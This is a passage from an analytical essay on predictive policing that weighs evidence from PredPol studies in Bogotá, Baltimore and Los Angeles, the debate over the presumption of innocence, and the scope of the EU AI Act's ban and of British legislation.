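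In Usaquén, where 13 per cent of victims reported the crime, the model predicted a fifth of the correct number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28 per cent reported, it predicted 26 per cent too many hot spots. An area in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model selected it. Dividing the predictions by each district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the correct number, but the model still often picked the wrong places within a district.

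The Bogotá results weaken the defence that victims' reports are neutral data, but they don't straightforwardly help Ferris. If racialised people distrust the police and report less crime, the software will send them fewer patrols, and they will be under-protected rather than over-policed. They also may not report less. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which police learned of 44 per cent of assaults where both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other racial pairings.

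### Is the software worse than a crime map?

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) comes closer to the comparison missing from Ferris's cases. Semsar, Waters and colleagues used Baltimore crime records to test PredPol against traditional hot spot maps, which show where recorded crime has been densest. Each simulation ran for 300 days, and eight scenarios varied the number of officers, the types of crime, and whether victims' reports counted alongside crimes discovered by police.

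PredPol detected the most crime in seven of the eight scenarios. In five, it also had the smallest gap between the shares of police assigned to Black and White neighbourhoods. But inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew under PredPol in all eight, usually faster than under the maps, so the ranking might reverse over a longer period. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards White ones when it used all crime records.

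These results count against any general claim that prediction software makes patrols more unequal than older methods do. They are weaker evidence on whether either method is fair. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. Semsar and colleagues also treated the police records as a complete list of crimes, so any bias in those records became part of their "true" crime rate.

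### Arrests in Los Angeles

In simulations, officers go where the software sends them, but real officers may not, and they decide whom to stop when they arrive. The main field evidence comes from an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day officers received a map marked with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The map showed boxes chosen by either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, and the officers did not know which.

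In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on analyst days and algorithm days and found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people arrested. In the Southwest division, for example, police arrested 1,887 Black people on analyst days and 1,818 on the same number of algorithm days. The Markup describes the research as the work of PredPol's founders, who had an interest in the result, but random assignment makes the result harder to dismiss.

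Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, from 169 to 326 when adjusted for unequal numbers of days. The algorithm's boxes also contained about twice as much reported crime, so arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third. The Black share of arrests in the boxes rose from 70 to 76 per cent in Southwest and from 6 to 15 per cent in Foothill, and stayed at 26 per cent in North Hollywood. These differences were not statistically significant, but with so few arrests the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

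The experiment could not show whether arrests on analyst days were already biased, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. The proportions would also be equal if both maps led to equally discriminatory policing. The researchers lacked data on stops and searches, which matter more to Ferris's argument, and arrests made up only 1.6 per cent of the department's contacts with the public. The design could not reveal a feedback loop either, because analyst days and algorithm days alternated in the same divisions and added to the same records. The experiment does provide evidence that, for burglary and vehicle crime, replacing an analyst with an algorithm did not noticeably change who was arrested in the short run.

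Jabri's working paper *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) examines the effect of designating a place as a PredPol box. In November 2019, a large American police department added two kinds of burglary to its forecasts, which changed the boxes officers saw. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare places officers were told to patrol with similar places they were not told to patrol.

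Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in and around the boxes, while arrests of Black people for these crimes did not. Traffic arrests of Black people rose inside the boxes, but the increase was only marginally significant. Jabri says the pattern is consistent with officers enforcing the law more harshly against Black people inside a box. It could also mean that patrols deterred white offenders more than Black offenders. These findings are compatible with the Los Angeles result, because extra patrols may affect racial groups unequally however the location was chosen.

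### Where PredPol sent police

The Markup's analysis covers far more places than either field study, but it examines predictions rather than what officers did. It matched 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American cities and counties, made between 2018 and early 2021, with census data on areas of 600 to 3,000 people. The news site Gizmodo had found the predictions unsecured online.

In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in areas that PredPol targeted less than the median area or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four jurisdictions and of Latino residents in seven. In 27 jurisdictions, the most heavily targeted areas had a disproportionate number of low-income households. This income finding is better evidence for Ferris's claim about class than the inputs of the European systems, because it shows which areas the software targeted.

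Census data cannot establish whether this was over-policing, because victims in the targeted areas may have reported more crime. PredPol made that defence when The Markup asked about a 2018 study led by one of its founders. The study estimated that in Indianapolis the software would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. It also described a modified algorithm that would narrow the gap but be somewhat less accurate. PredPol's chief executive said the company had not adopted the change because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates".

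The predictions may have made little difference. Eleven departments gave The Markup usable arrest data, and arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. Officers may have ignored the software, or they may have patrolled those areas just as heavily without a prediction. Either explanation would cast doubt on Ferris's fourth step, that police act on the prediction.

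### Officers' intuition as the alternative

Defenders of prediction argue that without software police would fall back on hunches and prejudice. Alikhademi, Drobina and colleagues (2021), in *A review of predictive policing from the perspective of fairness*, write that algorithms "can overcome and mitigate human prejudices" but can also entrench them. The Los Angeles experiment is the best evidence for the defence, since the algorithm's boxes contained twice as much reported crime as the analysts' boxes. But it compared the algorithm with analysts who had computers and intelligence files, not with patrol officers relying on instinct. HART had only a tiny advantage over Durham's custody officers in assessing individuals.

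Critics reply that officers' intuition produced the training data, so using the software does not avoid it. This is true of discovered crime and police intelligence, but much less so of reported crime. Even where it is true, it shows only that the software reproduces officers' prejudice, which would remain if the force stopped using the software. Critics also need to show that the software makes policing worse. According to the review, Lum and Isaac argue that it does, because a supposedly "bias-free" algorithm makes biased policing seem legitimate. That is plausible, but none of the experiments measured it.

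### Does crime fall?

If the patrols prevented a lot of crime, a force might accept some inequality in return. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported the original PredPol trials in Los Angeles and Kent. In Los Angeles, crime fell by 7.4 per cent at the average level of patrol when officers used the algorithm's maps, and by 3.5 per cent when they used the analysts'. Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom worked on the trial, say that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm had done better than the analysts. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of evaluations, therefore appears to be wrong to present the 7.4 per cent as a significant reduction compared with analysts' maps.

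Akpinar and colleagues report mixed results elsewhere in the United States. A 2014 analysis of a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime had fallen. In Pittsburgh, serious violent crime dropped by 34 per cent in temporary hot spots and 24 per cent in long-standing ones. Officers there made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so police can act on predictions without arresting more people.

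Jabri found about three fewer serious crimes per 1,000 boxes per shift, a reduction of nearly 30 per cent, and no sign that crime had moved to neighbouring boxes. The margin of error was wide, from almost no effect to about six fewer crimes. Even the boxes the software chose had only 9.3 serious crimes per 1,000 boxes per shift, or less than a 1 per cent chance each, but that was over five times the average for all the places the software had ever flagged. The Markup's *Prediction* series found that PredPol, by then called Geolitica, was right less than 1 per cent of the time in Plainfield, New Jersey. Jabri's results show that forecasts can be wrong this often and still pick out riskier places.

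Deterrence can also weaken the feedback loop, because when patrols prevent burglaries, victims in the box report fewer of them and the software should send officers elsewhere. But Jabri found that calls to police about gunfire increased in the boxes, perhaps because officers heard shots themselves or because residents were more willing to call with police nearby. The department used those calls in its forecasts, so patrols helped produce data that would send more patrols there. Jabri did not track whether this kept police coming back, but the finding is the closest any of these field studies comes to observing Ferris's loop.

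## Judging people before an offence, and the case for a ban

Ferris would object to scoring individuals even if a police force had clean data and software that cut crime without widening any racial gap. He thinks it is wrong to treat people as criminals for something they have not done.

### Groups and individuals

A risk score places a person in a group and estimates how often members of that group offend. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* cite a 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice similarly described credit scoring as assigning a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assuming that person will behave like the others.

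If 100 people each have a perfectly accurate risk score of 30 per cent, about 30 of them will offend and 70 will not, and police cannot tell from the score who will. A better model might sort them into 40 people with a 60 per cent risk and 60 with a 10 per cent risk. If police visited only the first 40, they would still visit about 16 people who would not offend and miss about six who would.

A risk score differs from ordinary suspicion because it concerns an offence that has not happened, though Ferris doesn't put the argument this way. Defenders of prediction can reply that all evidence is a matter of probability, since a court that trusts an eyewitness also relies on how often such witnesses are right. But an eyewitness describes a past event, so the suspect can answer with an alibi, which is impossible for a future offence. A person with a high score can correct mistakes in the data,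 but has nothing left to dispute if the data are accurate.

The objection is stronger when the score depends on what other people have done. RisCanvi, a tool that Spanish prisons use in parole decisions, includes a prisoner's "criminal or antisocial friends" and relatives with a criminal history among its factors. The West Midlands violence model and ProKid also used information about associates or relatives. Fair Trials calls this "criminalisation by association". A parent's record may well help to predict a child's offending, but the complaint is that children cannot choose their parents, and that no court would convict them for their parents' crimes.

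Unproven intelligence can also come to seem more reliable as it passes through a system. Fair Trials reports that Dutch police use a Top400 listing as evidence of criminality, although uncorroborated reports may have contributed to the listing. An officer who checks the list sees an official designation and may never learn what it was based on.

### The presumption of innocence

Ferris and Fair Trials describe all this as an attack on the presumption of innocence, the rule that the state must treat people as innocent until a court finds them guilty. The rule appears in the European Convention on Human Rights, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and a 2016 EU directive. In 2021 Fair Trials wrote that undermining the presumption was "the very purpose" of predictive systems.

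The same report concedes that existing law gives this claim little support. The European Court of Human Rights has held that measures taken before a charge generally fall outside the presumption of innocence, and that preventive measures such as surveillance are not criminal sanctions. The directive protects suspects and accused persons, but it is unclear whether someone police mark as a risk counts as a suspect. Fair Trials points out that the court has sometimes treated the presumption as a broader principle. The court also defines a "charge" partly by whether the authorities have substantially affected the person's situation. A lawyer could argue that months of police visits have that effect, but a court would have to extend the case law to accept this.

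The claim is therefore stronger ethically than under current law. But a forecast is not a finding of guilt, so even the ethical argument requires Ferris to show that the consequences resemble punishment, and this varies between systems. German police use the RADAR-iTE tool to assess people they regard as potential Islamist terrorists. According to Ferris and Lyall, the consequences include surveillance, deportation and "preventive detention" lasting from several days to months. Detention for months is very close to punishment, whatever its legal classification, but an extra police patrol is not.

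The right to privacy may offer a better legal argument. Fair Trials' *Regulating Artificial Intelligence for Use in Criminal Justice Systems in the EU*, an undated policy paper that lists Ferris as a contact, notes that targeted surveillance interferes with privacy even if the presumption of innocence does not apply. But governments can justify this interference if it is lawful and proportionate. A court would therefore examine each measure separately, which favours regulation more than a general ban.

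### Prevention, help and coercion

Fair Trials accepts that preventing crime is a legitimate aim. Police already act on probabilities when they send officers to a football match or watch the home of a man who has threatened his former wife. Few people would want them to wait for an assault. An objection to all prediction would rule out these precautions too, so the moral objection must concern how far police intrude on someone and what evidence they have.

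Risk assessment can also direct help to people in danger. VioGén, a Spanish police system, estimates the risk to people who have reported gender-based violence. A low score may lead to phone calls from the police, and an extreme one to security patrols or monitoring of the victim's home. By September 2023 it had assessed about 770,000 cases. Ferris and Lyall object that it relies on officers' reports of what women told them, and that it misses violence when victims do not report it, as is common among migrant women. These are good reasons to improve the system, but the police must still decide which victims to protect first, and Ferris and Lyall do not explain how the police should do that without VioGén.

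Ferris has a better reply when a system mixes care with policing. Fair Trials argues that tools for scoring children give police a role in "care", and so draw children into the justice system when the authorities should be keeping them out. Families who refused the Top400's help were threatened with the removal of their children, which supports this argument. So does the Gangs Matrix, the London Metropolitan Police's database of alleged gang members. According to the Fair Trials policy paper, schools, health services and housing providers received the names and details of people on the database, who then risked eviction or exclusion from education. Of the 3,800 people listed, 78 per cent were Black.

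Help becomes coercion when a family cannot refuse it without a penalty, or when the police can use what the family tells a social worker. A welfare service could avoid both problems by making its help voluntary and keeping its files from the police. Ferris's reply is a strong argument for separating welfare services from the police, but not for abandoning risk assessment in child welfare.

### Why a ban and not safeguards?

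Some defenders of prediction accept much of this criticism and want regulation. In their article on HART, Oswald, Grace and colleagues suggested that public authorities could try unproven algorithms in a controlled way for a limited time. The Fair Trials policy paper, which cites sources up to 2020, took a similar position, asking for strict rules and a complete ban only "in some circumstances". Developers would have to submit their systems to independent tests for discrimination before and after deployment. Defendants would learn that an algorithm had influenced their case, and officials would have to give written reasons for their decisions.

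The best argument for regulation is that an algorithm is easier to audit than a police officer. A tester can give the software the same file twice, change only the postcode, and compare the scores, which nobody can do with an officer's suspicion. In an example from the Fair Trials paper, Dutch police had made the Crime Anticipation System's variables public, so outsiders could see that they included the number of "non-Western" residents. The paper even suggested using AI to search police and court decisions for patterns of discrimination.

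By 2021 Fair Trials had concluded that no safeguards "short of a full statutory prohibition" would be enough. One difficulty is that testing for racial bias requires data on ethnicity, which most European countries do not collect. This is a strong reason to keep untested systems out of use, but a country could change its law on data collection, as Fair Trials asks.

Removing biased variables works badly, because other variables still act as proxies for them and the biased variables are often the useful ones. Removing a variable can also create unfairness. Women reoffend less often than men, so a tool that ignores gender will overestimate women's risk. The Fair Trials policy paper makes this point about COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Regulators would do better to test a system's results than to prescribe its inputs.

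Transparency helps only people who know that a system has scored them. Ferris and Lyall, who report that people often do not know, want police to notify anyone who faces consequences because of an automated system. Police could reasonably answer that notifying people under covert surveillance would defeat its purpose. Transparency is therefore hardest to achieve for some of the most intrusive uses of these systems.

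Ferris argues that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, weakens the usual last safeguard, a human who can overrule the software. Ferris and Lyall report that Spanish officers follow VioGén's score in 95 per cent of cases. That could reflect automation bias, but officers may also agree with the score because it is usually sensible. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to see how officers respond when the score is wrong.

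The Fair Trials paper cites research on American courts in which decision-makers were more willing to overrule a risk tool to detain a defendant than to release one. In Kentucky, defendants became less likely to be released within three days of arrest after judges began using such a tool. Among those released, the rates of re-arrest and failure to appear in court did not change significantly. Officials may therefore follow a tool's harsh recommendations but override its lenient ones, which makes human review a poor protection for defendants.

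Both sides of the debate over a ban can cite a recent Dutch case. The probation service had used OxRec, an algorithm that predicts reoffending, about 44,000 times a year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an investigation found that the tool misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, used outdated data, broke privacy law and risked discrimination. The justice ministry told the service to adjust the tool or stop using it. Regulation worked in that investigators found the faults and the ministry acted, but this happened only after the service had used the tool on a very large scale. The European Commission had also cited OxRec as an example of the opportunities that prediction offers.

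Ferris shows that each safeguard is weak alone. He does not show that combining them would fail everywhere, or that officers would be fairer without software. Ferris and Lyall add that accuracy is "not a panacea", because an accurate system would reproduce the discrimination in its data. That is true of a system that accurately predicts arrests, but not of one that accurately predicts burglaries. The case for a ban is much weaker for maps of reported burglary than for secret scores that can lead to detention or the removal of a child, where it is strongest because a mistake does great harm and the person cannot contest it.

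### How the demand grew

In 2021 Fair Trials called for a ban on systems that predict, profile or assess people's risk of criminal behaviour, and for strict safeguards on other uses of AI and automated decision-making. It still takes that position on its campaign page, *Artificial intelligence (AI), data and criminal justice*. In 2025 Ferris and Lyall went further and supported a prohibition on "all uses of AI and algorithms" in law enforcement and criminal justice.

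Taken literally, the 2025 demand would cover software that matches fingerprints. It would also stop police from using AI to look for discrimination in their own decisions, a use the earlier policy paper had recommended. The evidence in the 2025 report concerns prediction, video surveillance and police databases, so it does not support a ban this wide. The change may not be entirely Ferris's own, because the passage endorses the demands of partner organisations in four countries. The report also calls for testing, transparency and redress where governments have not yet introduced a ban, so he still supports safeguards as a temporary measure.

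### What the EU has banned

The EU's AI Act contains a narrower ban. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a criminal offence "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of residence, number of children and type of car as examples of such characteristics. Police systems that assess the risk of offending but that the ban does not cover count as "high-risk", and the Act requires trained staff to oversee them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

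The European Commission states in its guidelines that the ban does not cover place-based systems, because in principle they do not assess a specific individual. But if police use an area's score to profile someone who lives there, the system counts as person-based. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *Prohibited practices*, so the Court of Justice could take a different view.

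Ferris and Lyall are right that this is a large gap, since they found at least nine hotspot systems in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain. Forecasts for places can also affect individuals directly. In Berlin, police may check and search people in officially designated crime areas without concrete suspicion, so someone who walks through one loses a legal protection even though no system has scored them.

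Ferris and Lyall's main criticism is less accurate. They say the ban is "meaningless" because it exempts AI that supports a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, and police can simply claim that their software only supports humans. But the exemption applies only if the human assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity", which the European Commission says will typically mean that a reasonable suspicion already exists. A force that scores people whom nobody suspects cannot qualify merely by having an officer read the results.

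The guidelines also describe an unnamed police tool for scoring children, in terms that match the Fair Trials policy paper's account of ProKid almost word for word. The European Commission concludes that such a tool is likely to be illegal. The ban therefore has some force, because it probably covers one of Ferris's own main examples. It may already have had commercial effects. Ferris and Lyall report that KeyCrime, the Italian company behind a prediction system called Delia, went into liquidation and blamed uncertainty about the Act.

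Their criticism is more convincing for people already in the justice system. The exemption refers to a person's involvement in a criminal activity, which suggests a crime that has happened or is under way. Yet the European Commission also exempts a tool that helps a judge estimate whether a defendant will offend again, even if its training data include income and employment status. On that reading, police could probably still use a system like HART, which scored people under arrest. Neither the Act nor the guidelines define "objective and verifiable facts", so police may also argue that the term covers intelligence reports.

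The Act also applies only to AI systems, and most of the systems Ferris and Lyall studied do not use AI. A points system or a list with fixed criteria may therefore fall outside the ban even if it relies only on personal characteristics.

Authorities have had the power to enforce the Act's prohibitions since August 2025, but about six months later the Future of Privacy Forum reported that none had announced any action. Ferris and Lyall say that people can complain to a national authority, but that the Act does not require the authority to offer them a remedy.

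### British law

The AI Act does not bind British police, and recent British legislation has loosened a limit on automated decisions. In March 2025 more than 30 organisations, including Statewatch, warned that the Data (Use and Access) Bill would let police make fully automated decisions about people if they did not use specially protected data, such as ethnicity. The previous rule allowed such decisions only if the law required or authorised them. The organisations argued that postcodes could still act as a proxy for race. The bill became law that year, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing*.

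In June 2025 Siân Berry, a Green MP, proposed a ban as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, with eight other MPs as sponsors. It was much wider than the EU's ban because it covered all automated decision-making as well as AI, included predictions based on location or past criminal behaviour, and omitted the word "solely". Berry told Parliament that, beyond problems of accuracy and bias, the technologies infringed privacy and the presumption of innocence "at their heart". Computer Weekly reported that she proposed a separate amendment with safeguards, including a right to ask for human involvement in police decisions.

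As an opposition MP, Berry needed the government's support to get either amendment into the bill. Parallel Parliament's *All 34 Lord Katz contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026* records that the bill returned to the House of Lords for a late stage on 27 April 2026 and has since become law. Meanwhile, the government was developing its own prediction tools. Documents Statewatch obtained in 2025 showed that the Ministry of Justice was working on a system to predict who would commit murder.
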